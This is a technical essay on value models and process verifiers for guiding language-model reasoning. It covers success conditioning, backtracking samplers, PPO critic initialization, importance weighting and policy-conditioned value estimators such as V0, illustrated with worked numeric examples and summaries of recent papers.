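The policy then takes each step with probability proportional to $\pi(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)$. This becomes success conditioning as $\beta$ approaches zero and returns to $\pi$ as $\beta$ grows. If $\beta$ is about 0.42, so that $e^{1/\beta}=11$, the weights in the flour example are 3 and 7. The policy then divides by 3/4 in 56 percent of its attempts and uses quarter-cups in 44 percent. If it follows the formula at both steps, it succeeds 82.5 percent of the time.

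*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general version of this weight and criticises earlier methods for using $e^{V^\pi/\beta}$ instead. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponential favours quarter-cups by a factor of 55, while the correct weight favours them by a factor of 3. The paper reports higher accuracy on GSM8K than two of these earlier methods, with less divergence from the original model. So $V^\pi$ is enough to solve the penalised problem if it is used in the right formula.

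### Using another policy's value in the same formula

Now suppose the verifier learned from policy B, which succeeds 90 percent of the time after dividing by 3/4 and 60 percent after converting to quarter-cups. Multiplying these success rates by $\pi$'s step probabilities gives 0.675 and 0.15, so the guided model divides by 3/4 in 82 percent of its attempts. This matches neither $\pi$ conditioned on success, which would do so in 50 percent, nor B conditioned on success, because the formula never uses B's step probabilities.

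If $\pi$ finishes alone after this choice, it succeeds only 27 percent of the time, less than the 30 percent it achieves with no guidance. Taking the step with the highest score is worse still, at 20 percent. The improvement guarantee fails because it relies on the value before a step being the average of the values after it. For B's values averaged over $\pi$'s steps,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,V^{B}([s,a])$$

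generally differs from $V^B(s)$, so the terms no longer cancel over a whole solution. If exact scores also guide the last step, every answer is still correct, since finished solutions have the same value under both policies. Only the mix of methods is wrong.

### Why a search does better than the score predicts

Even exact values of $\pi$ are too low as forecasts for a system that keeps searching, because they give the chance of success when plain $\pi$ writes everything after the current choice. Later selection can also change which route is better. Suppose route X needs two more steps, each of which $\pi$ gets right 60 percent of the time, and route Y needs one step, which $\pi$ gets right 40 percent of the time. Plain $\pi$ should take Y, because its chance of success is 0.4 on Y and 0.36 on X. But if the search samples four candidates at every step and has exact scores, it succeeds 95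 percent of the time on X and 87 percent on Y. X gains more because the search can catch an error at each of its two steps. The verifier sends the search down Y, the worse route, even though it comes from the same network that writes the solutions, because its scores are for plain $\pi$ and the deployed policy includes the search.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, with rewards between 0 and 1. In a version with 20 binary choices, $\pi$ makes every choice at random. Answers that begin with 1 always earn 1/512. Answers that begin with 0 earn 1 if their last ten choices are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so they average 1/1024. A beam search that uses exact values of $\pi$ and keeps at most 512 prefixes discards every answer beginning with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling each choice in proportion to $\pi$'s value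 earns a reward of 1 a third of the time. The beam search still beats $\pi$'s average, as the improvement argument implies, but that average is very low.

### How small errors grow

The formulas above also need exact values, and Rohatgi and colleagues show how quickly small errors can make their results wrong. In their first example, a model writes a string of a's, b's and c's at random, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. A correct sampler should write a and b equally often. Suppose the verifier scores every c-free prefix ending in a 10 percent too high and is otherwise exact. The sampler then writes a 52.4 percent of the time. This is hard to notice in a short string, but over 10,000 letters it produces about 5,240 a's, while correct sampling produces an average of 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the two distributions barely overlap.

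Every string in this example still succeeds, so the error harms the variety of the output but not its accuracy. In another example from the same paper, the error does reduce reward. The verifier gives each prefix the score of the prefix one step earlier, so every possible next step gets the same score and the guided model behaves exactly like the unguided one. Guidance then has no benefit, even though the scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two.

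A search that can go back can still use a late score to undo a bad step. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, a random walk that can delete steps as well as add them. At a prefix $s$, it moves forward to $[s,a]$ with weight $\pi(a\mid s)\hat V([s,a])$, where $\hat V$ is the learned score, or back to the previous prefix with weight $\hat V(s)$. For technical reasons, it also stays where it is half the time. If the scores are exact, the forward weights add up to $\hat V(s)$, so the walk goes forward and back equally often. Suppose the verifier gives the prefix that divides by 3/4 a score of 0.8 when its value is 0.2, but scores finished answers correctly. The forward weights then add up to only 0.2, so four out of five moves from that prefix go back.

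If the system can check finished solutions exactly, the walk eventually samples them in the right proportions even when the intermediate scores are wrong. Errors in those scores affect only how long the walk takes. The link between a prefix and its extension $c$ has the same weight in both directions, $\pi(c)\hat V(c)$, where $\pi(c)$ is the probability that $\pi$ writes $c$. In the long run, such a walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution $y$ has only one link, and exact checking makes $\hat V(y) = R(y)$, so the walk visits $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)R(y)$, as success conditioning requires.

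For solutions of $H$ steps and scores within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the walk may stop partway through a solution, the basic version has to run about $H$ times, for a total of order $H^3$ moves. That is a lot of computation for long solutions, but far less than repeated sampling needs when correct answers are exponentially rare. The assumption about errors is also strong, because the verifier must give a score of exactly zero to every prefix from which the policy has no chance of reaching a correct answer.

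Rohatgi and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for errors that are small only on average and for systems without an exact final check. The average must be over the prefixes of successful solutions, and they prove that a small average error over everything $\pi$ writes isn't enough. But an outcome-trained verifier learns from everything $\pi$ writes. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of a prefix $s$ by $V^\pi(s)/V^\pi(q)$, which is at most $1/V^\pi(q)$. If $\pi$ solves a question 30 percent of the time, the average squared error over successful solutions is therefore at most about 3.3 times the average over everything $\pi$ writes. The increase can be much larger on hard questions, where guidance could help most. If $\pi$ solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, the factor can be as large as 1,000.

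The VGB experiments mostly test whether the method reproduces the right distribution, and they don't include maths problems. On the a, b and c task with a trained verifier, VGB came closer to the target than sampling without backtracking, by a margin that grew with the length of the string. When a small model completed sequences of brackets from an unusual opening, no tested setting of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70 but did about the same on two other measures. These gains generally required extra computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to image generation, where large verifier errors again slow it down but don't change its target.

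### Keeping the score fixed during training

Training can build the guidance into the network, so the improved policy no longer needs a verifier when it is used. As the policy learns, a frozen score describes an older and weaker version of it. Whether this is a problem depends on the training target. Success conditioning and the $\beta$ formula define their targets with the old policy's probabilities and values, which don't need updating as the network moves towards the target.

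Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, use values in this way. One version of their method trains a value model on solutions from the current policy, then keeps it fixed while the policy learns. For a step before the final answer, the loss is

$$\frac12\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \big(\hat V([s,a])-\hat V(s)\big)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. The loss makes a step more likely if it raises the value and less likely if it lowers it.

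For this loss to lead to the $\beta$ formula, $\hat V$ should be $\beta\log\big(1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)V^\pi\big)$. A model trained by squared error on outcomes learns plain $V^\pi$ instead. In the flour example with $\beta$ at 0.42, using $V^\pi$ gives the two methods target probabilities of 0.59 and 0.51, which add up to more than 1, so the trained policy can only approximate them. A larger $\beta$ makes the discrepancy smaller.

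After three rounds of training, Llama 3 8B improved from 74.6 to 80.6 percent on GSM8K and from 22.5 to 26.5 percent on MATH. The main experiments took their values from a tree search rather than the fixed value model, so they don't show how well that model works. Zhang, Cui and colleagues generated new solutions and new values at the start of each round, so no value was needed for more than one round.

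Suppose the policy in the flour example has learned the success-conditioned behavior, so that it always succeeds and uses each method half the time. Both methods now have a value of 1, so another round with updated values would change nothing. A round with the old values of 0.2 and 0.6 would raise the share of quarter-cups to 75 percent, even though the policy no longer has trouble with division.

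When outcomes depend on chance, as they do for an agent that uses live tools, old scores can also lower the success rate that a policy eventually reaches. Suppose an agent succeeds 30 percent of the time after consulting a database and 50 percent after searching the web, but could learn to succeed 90 percent of the time with the database and 60 percent with the web. Repeated updates with the original scores permanently push it towards the web. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that success conditioning with values recomputed every round converges to the best policy that uses only steps the original policy sometimes took, so with recomputed values the agent would eventually return to the database.

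### Refitting the score on guided samples

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, keep the language model fixed and retrain the value model. They first train it on four responses per prompt from the original policy $\pi$. Then they use it to guide that policy, collect the guided responses and train the value model again on those. The new score estimates the expected reward of the guided policy, not that of $\pi$.

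The refitted verifier's score is a better forecast for a system that will go on searching, but it no longer fits the success-conditioning formula. In the flour example, a perfectly guided policy succeeds with both methods, so the refitted verifier scores both at 1. The formula then assigns division a probability of 75 percent again, instead of 50. This doesn't hurt a search, which can finish correctly with either method, but a developer who wants a faithful sample of $\pi$'s correct solutions needs the original $V^\pi$.

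Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries, dialogue and general instructions, where a learned preference model supplies the reward. In dialogue, beam search reached an average reward of about 2.8 with the original value model, 3.1 after one refit and 3.15 after two. For summaries, refitting added only 0.05 to a gain of about 1 over the unguided model. More data could explain some of the improvement, though going from four to five ordinary samples per prompt had made little difference.

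Zhou and colleagues have the guided policy write the beginning of a solution and the original policy $\pi$ finish it. This improves coverage, and the labels still describe $\pi$, so the method is the natural choice for anyone using the formulas above.

Liu and colleagues also used a value model trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to guide two other Llama models. The table gives the average reward.

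| Policy | Unguided | Guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| 3B (generated the training data) | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
| 8B | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

The gains are nearly equal, so the value model was clearly useful across model sizes. But the search also used it to choose among finished responses, whose reward doesn't depend on which model generated them. The experiment also didn't compare it with value models trained on the 1B or 8B model's own responses.

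Their safety experiment did include such a comparison, and the mismatched value model performed better at guiding a safety-trained Llama 3. Without guidance, Llama 3 gave safe responses to 92.9 percent of prompts designed to provoke harmful ones. A value model trained on its own responses raised this to 96.1 percent, and one trained on an uncensored model's responses raised it to 97.5 percent. With 200 test prompts, the difference is only about three responses. For the uncensored model, the value model trained on its own responses did better by a clearer margin, 86.2 to 81.0 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mismatched value model helped Llama 3 more because the uncensored model's responses are more diverse. The uncensored model also fails more often, so its data contain many more examples of what to avoid.

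### Starting a critic from a reward model

PPO instead handles a changing policy by updating its critic throughout training. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, since both networks read text and output a number. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) found that this can ruin training when a model reasons at length. The model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell too.

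The reward model had learned to score only complete responses, so its scores on prefixes had no reason to be values. In practice it gave lower scores to earlier prefixes, apparently because they were less complete. PPO estimates the advantage of a token from later changes in the critic's score:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^l\big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward at each token, zero until the end, and $\lambda$ is commonly 0.95. Suppose the score rises by 0.001 with every token, whatever the text says. A token far from the end then gets a false advantage of about 0.02, and later tokens get less. True advantages average zero under the current policy, so a persistent positive average is itself a sign that the critic isn't that policy's value function. Yuan and colleagues found that this bias favoured early tokens, and they blame it for the shorter answers.

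With $\lambda=1$, the sum reduces to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, and the critic is only a baseline. Nikulkov's frozen critic worked well in this setting. With a smaller $\lambda$, the critic's errors affect the direction of the update, so an arbitrary critic can add bias. Yuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't, but the failure they diagnose is a bias of this kind.

To fix this, they train the critic before PPO begins. They sample responses from the fixed starting policy and fit the critic's score at every token to the final reward. This is essentially how one trains an ORM, so the critic starts as an estimate of the starting policy's value. They also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and keep it at 0.95 or slightly higher for the policy. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away contributes less than 1 percent of its size to a critic's target, so it barely affects what the critic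 learns at early tokens.

The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems from the AIME. Ordinary PPO reached 5.6 percent accuracy, and pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4 percent. Adding the separate $\lambda$ for the critic raised it to 41.9 percent, above the 35.8 percent of GRPO, which has no critic. In a separate comparison of pretraining lengths, accuracy was 20.6 percent after 50 steps, 30.1 percent after 100 and 25.1 percent after 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to possible overfitting.

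An outcome-trained verifier with a score at every token is a sensible starting point for a critic if its training solutions came from the policy to be trained. If they came from another policy, the critic starts with that policy's values, and when $\lambda$ is below 1, the difference affects the first updates. Continued training or giving the critic information about the policy it is scoring can correct this, but the policy may already have become worse by then.

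## Refitting the score or giving it information about the policy

A verifier whose only input is the text must give the flour prefix "8 − 2 = 6" a single score, although policy A finishes correctly from there 20 percent of the time and policy B 90 percent. A developer who needs probabilities for several policies must therefore fit a score to each one or give the verifier information about which policy will continue. Fitting with fresh rollouts takes the most computation per policy, and reweighting old solutions takes less. Once a network accepts a description of the policy as an input, adding another policy takes almost no extra computation.

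### Running the new policy

Fresh rollouts measure the right quantity directly. Park and colleagues needed rollouts on only 500 problems, but that can still require a lot of generated text. With eight solutions per problem, ten steps per solution and eight completions per step, 500 problems need 320,000 completions. Outcome labels require less generated text because each finished solution provides a label for all of its own prefixes.

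This takes a modest amount of one-time computation for a model that stays in service for months. It is much harder to justify during reinforcement learning, when the policy changes with every update. Some training methods sample several continuations from each segment of a solution, and Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this gives unbiased values but requires a great deal of computation.

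### Reweighting old solutions

Suppose a developer has thousands of solutions from the old policy $\pi$ and wants the value of a new policy $\pi'$. A correct completion is correct whoever writes it, so only the frequencies are wrong. Importance weighting corrects them by multiplying each old outcome by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the completion to the old one's:

$$V^{\pi'}(s)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid s)\,\frac{\pi'(y\mid s)}{\pi(y\mid s)}\,R(s,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\,R(s,y)\big].$$

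For simplicity, suppose the prefix in the flour example has one right completion and one wrong one. The right completion has probability 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B, so its weight is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The wrong one has weight 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If A completes the prefix ten times and succeeds twice, the weighted average is 2 × 4.5/10 = 0.9, which equals B's value and required no completions sampled from B.

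The new model only has to read the old completions and compute the probability of each token. The weight is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens:

$$w(y)=\prod_t \frac{\pi'(y_t\mid s,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid s,y_{<t})}.$$

A developer can train a verifier in the same way, by multiplying the loss at each prefix by the weight of the tokens that follow it. The method works only if $\pi$ at least occasionally writes every kind of completion that $\pi'$ writes. If A never converts the flour to quarter-cups, the developer can't learn how well B does that by reweighting A's completions.

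Long solutions cause a worse problem. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has variance 0.01 at each token, so that the two policies' probabilities typically differ by about 10 percent, and suppose the tokens are independent. Over 1,000 tokens, the variance of $\log w$ is 10. Assume also that $\log w$ has a normal distribution, which makes $w$ lognormal. The average of $w$ under $\pi$ is always 1, and for a lognormal variable with that average, the average of $w^2$ is $e^{\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\log w$. By the usual measure of effective sample size, $n$ weighted samples are worth

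$$n\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=n\,e^{-\sigma^2}$$

ordinary ones. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, it takes about 22,000 old solutions to carry the information of one new one.

Nearly all the weight falls on a few solutions. Under these assumptions, the median weight is 0.007, and half of the total comes from the 0.08 percent of solutions with weights above 148. A batch of 1,000 solutions will often contain none of these, and the estimate will usually be far too low when that happens. But with 100 tokens left to write, 2.7 old completions give as much information as one new one, so reweighting can work well near the end of a solution.

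Real token ratios are neither independent nor normally distributed, so 22,000 is only an illustration. But the weights also vary for reasons unrelated to success. If B tends to write "Remaining flour: 6 cups" rather than "8 − 2 = 6", that tendency changes the weight of every completion containing either phrase. PPO uses similar ratios, but it compares policies that are only a few updates apart, clips each token's ratio and doesn't multiply the ratios over the whole solution.

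### The policy as an input

Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, cite this large variance as a reason to try a different method. They train one network on many policies to estimate $V(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of the policy's weights. The network can then estimate the value of a policy that was not in its training data.

*Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) had just proposed a simpler version that leaves out the state and predicts a policy's total reward from the start of an episode. It describes a policy by a "fingerprint", the policy's outputs in a small set of artificial situations. Training adjusts these situations along with the network so that the fingerprint captures the differences between policies that matter for the prediction.

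Both groups checked their networks by using them to design new policies. In a simulated swimming task, Faccio and colleagues froze a network that predicts total reward and adjusted randomly initialised policies to raise its prediction. The resulting policies earned 297 on average, compared with 225 for the best policy seen in training. These policies were small, and with deeper ones the method worked similarly well only in the simplest tasks. Faccio and colleagues name the number of policy parameters as the main limitation, which rules out feeding in a language model's billions of weights.

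Fingerprints scale better. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) combines them with Faccio and colleagues' approach and reports that three learned situations were enough to train a good policy for the swimming task and five were enough for a hopping robot.

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, give the value network a learned summary of the policy along with the state. They show that when the policy changes, the network's prediction for the new policy is at least as accurate as reusing its prediction for the old one if its errors on the two policies add up to no more than the distance between their true value functions. After a tiny update, keeping the old values may therefore work just as well. PPO with this critic earned about 40 percent more reward than ordinary PPO in most of the control tasks they tried. However, *Functional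 Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that researchers developed most of these methods at a comparatively small scale.

### V0: describing a model by its past results

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a description that works for language models of any size. It lists 256 questions the model has already tried and whether it succeeded on each. This is similar to a fingerprint, but it records results instead of actions.

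A frozen embedding model turns each question into 1,024 numbers. A small trained adapter then extracts 168 features of six numbers each. The last component is TabPFN, a network that other researchers pretrained to make predictions from small tables. It treats the 256 questions as rows with known results and the new question as a row with the result missing, and outputs a probability of success in a single pass. To evaluate another policy, a user replaces the 256 rows and keeps all the networks unchanged.

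The training data came from about 247 checkpoints of each of three models, saved during reinforcement learning, with ten attempts per question. Zhang and colleagues were worried about a shortcut, which is to predict each policy's overall success rate for every question and ignore the question itself. If half the histories come from a policy that solves 80 percent of questions and half from one that solves 20 percent, this shortcut lowers the cross-entropy from 1 bit to 0.72.

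They therefore add a ranking loss on pairs of questions with the same history $C$, where the policy solved $x_i$ and failed $x_j$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x_i,C)-s(x_j,C)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, so anything that the score $s$ adds for the policy's overall strength cancels. To get probabilities as well, they give this loss a weight of 0.25 and cross-entropy a weight of 0.75. The two needn't conflict. If the policy's success rates are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and exactly one of two attempts succeeds, the chance that it was the attempt at $x_i$ is

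$$\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right),$$

so with single outcomes as labels, the true log-odds minimise both losses.

The main comparison was with an ordinary value model, which has the same architecture as the policy and keeps training as the policy changes. In the table, "AUC" is the chance that the estimate ranks a question the policy usually solves above one it usually fails, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Checkpoints" is how often the estimate correctly picks which of two checkpoints does better on the same question. "Unseen" means the test questions never appeared in training.

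| Policy | Questions | AUC: ordinary | AUC: V0 | Checkpoints: ordinary | Checkpoints: V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | Some seen | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.675 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 4B | Some seen | 0.898 | 0.904 | 0.600 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Some seen | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.956 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | Unseen | 0.560 | 0.710 | 0.467 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3 4B | Unseen | 0.512 | 0.689 | 0.304 | 0.804 |
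| Qwen2.5 7B | Unseen | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.507 | 0.840 |

The results on unseen questions are more informative, because a value model can memorize which training questions were hard. The ordinary model does little better than chance on unseen questions, while V0 is clearly useful but far from precise.

Zhang and colleagues treat a high AUC as evidence that V0 has learned how a particular policy's abilities bear on a particular question. It isn't strong evidence of that. An estimate of the form

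$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{strength of the policy} - \text{difficulty of the question}$$

could do well on both measures while ranking questions identically for every policy. It would never notice that A is bad at division but good at everything else. The comparison didn't include an estimate of this kind. The ranking loss wouldn't prevent one either, since it cancels only the strength term, and it turned out to matter less than the argument for it suggests. In a separate experiment, it raised the AUC from 0.686 with cross-entropy alone to 0.705.

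The length of the history mattered more. With 32 past results, V0 picked the better checkpoint 77 percent of the time but had an AUC of only 0.54. With 512, the figures were 86 percent and 0.73. A short history is enough to estimate how strong a model is overall, but predicting which questions it will solve takes hundreds of past results.

V0 can give different models different sampling budgets for the same question, unlike the verifier in Park and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues used V0 to decide how many attempts a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model should make at each question during GRPO training. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 50.2 percent, compared with 41.0 percent with equal budgets and 44.6 percent with budgets based on success rates from the previous pass through the data. On four other benchmarks, results with V0's budgets ranged from 0.5 points worse to 2.8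 points better than with budgets based on those success rates.

### V0.5: adding a few rollouts

A frozen estimator will sometimes be badly wrong about an unusual question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, largely the same group, therefore check V0's prediction against a few rollouts. Their rewards are +1 and −1, so a success rate of 0.9 corresponds to an expected reward of 0.8. If $V$ is the prediction and $\bar v$ the average reward of $k$ rollouts, the combined estimate is

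$$w\,\bar v+(1-w)V,\qquad w=\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+1/k},\qquad \Delta^2=\max\!\Big(0,\,(\bar v-V)^2-\frac1k\Big).$$

Here $1/k$ is the largest possible variance of $\bar v$, and $\Delta^2$ estimates the squared error of the prediction. If the disagreement is small enough to be sampling noise, $w$ is 0 and the prediction does not change.

Suppose V0 predicts a success rate of 0.9, which is 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the policy makes four attempts. With three successes, $\bar v$ is 0.5 and its squared difference from 0.8 is 0.09, below the threshold of 0.25, so the estimate stays at 0.9. With one success, $\bar v$ is −0.5, $w$ is 0.85 and the estimated success rate drops to 0.35. The system then samples more attempts, up to 16 in total, because the conflict suggests the prediction was wrong.

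Zhang and colleagues used this estimate as the baseline in training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They report final accuracy more than 10 percent higher than with GRPO or DAPO, a variant of GRPO, across six sets of maths problems. Even without the extra sampling, four or eight attempts per question beat GRPO with 16. (They kept the total number of attempts per update constant, so fewer attempts meant more questions.)

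With only one or two attempts, training failed to converge because one unlucky attempt can override an accurate prediction. Under the formula, if V0 correctly predicts 0.9 and the single attempt fails, $w$ is 0.69 and the estimate falls to 0.28.

### Policy information in the middle of a solution

V0 and V0.5 estimate success from the question alone. Their estimates are enough to set a training baseline or a sampling budget, but they can't help a beam search choose between partial solutions to the same question.

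The V0 paper uses an example to argue that a partial solution doesn't necessarily reveal the ability of the policy that wrote it. The problem is to find the smallest distance from $1+i$ to a complex number $z$ for which $z-4/z$ is purely imaginary. A 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model both correctly derive that $z$ lies on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then uses the fact that $1+i$ is inside the circle and subtracts its distance from the centre from the radius, which gives $2-\sqrt2$. The smaller one switches to trigonometry and fails to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues put the value of the shared prefix near 0 for the small model and near 1 for the large one. They don't give measured success rates for the prefix, and they leave value estimates within a solution to later work.

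Shan and colleagues give a critic information about the policy at intermediate steps. Their critic is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons in writing, and outputs a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, for example 8 billion parameters and 0.29, and an instruction to infer the policy's abilities from what it has written so far. They report that this information improved results at every stage of training, and that even GPT-5 estimates values poorly without enough information about the policy.

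A model's size and average success rate describe its overall strength but not its specific weaknesses. Two models with the same size and average would get the same description even if only one could divide fractions, and a short prefix might not reveal the difference. The critic also keeps training alongside the policy, so the description only supplements refitting.

A policy's value can be hard to learn even when the policy is known. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics, which output a number without written reasoning, to estimate the values of a single fixed policy. The critics' errors were very similar across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the results varied a lot between random seeds. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a number improved more with size.

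### Reading the policy's own activations

The deployed model might contain information about its chance of success. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, fit a linear regression on the policy's internal activations and measures of its uncertainty about each token. The regression takes so little compute that they refit it at every training step. On held-out questions, for models with up to 120 billion parameters, it was competitive with a separate critic as large as the policy and often more accurate. However, the regression had the advantage of using activations from an attempted solution, while the critic saw only the question.

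Although the regression uses a complete attempt, its training target is the average result of *other* attempts at the same question. It therefore estimates the value of the question, as V0 does, rather than whether that attempt will succeed. Labels from rollouts that start partway through an attempt could change that, but the developer would have to run those rollouts.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) look for a signal that changes during a solution, without training on success rates. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt passed. For the first paragraph after the player has worked out the rule, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activations before the point where the text satisfies the rule from its average activations after it. They interpret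 movement along the resulting direction as the model's sense of being on the right track.

On AIME problems, the reading along this direction was higher when the model later described its answer as correct. It was lower in solutions where the model backtracked and dropped just before the backtracking. Pushing the activations in the positive direction made the model more likely to predict success and less likely to change course, so the direction affects the model's behavior and is more than a by-product of confident wording.

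The evidence doesn't show that the direction encodes the model's probability of success. Jiang and colleagues mostly compare it with stated confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Some of their results suggest that the direction doesn't track success alone. Replacing the variable names in a correct program with single letters lowered the reading, although the program still worked. When they trained the model to prefer a word, such as "keyboard", the reading rose on that word in ordinary sentences. After this training, asking the model to use the word in its variable names made it write fewer comments, as if it were more confident in its code.

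The best hint that the reading is linked to the model's own ability comes from fine-tuning on GSM8K, which raised the reading on reference answers to new GSM8K questions but not on answers to MATH-500 questions. However, fine-tuning also makes the style of GSM8K answers more familiar, which could raise the reading even if the model solved no more problems. A direct test would have Qwen complete the same partial solutions many times and check whether the reading predicts Qwen's success rate better than it predicts another model's.
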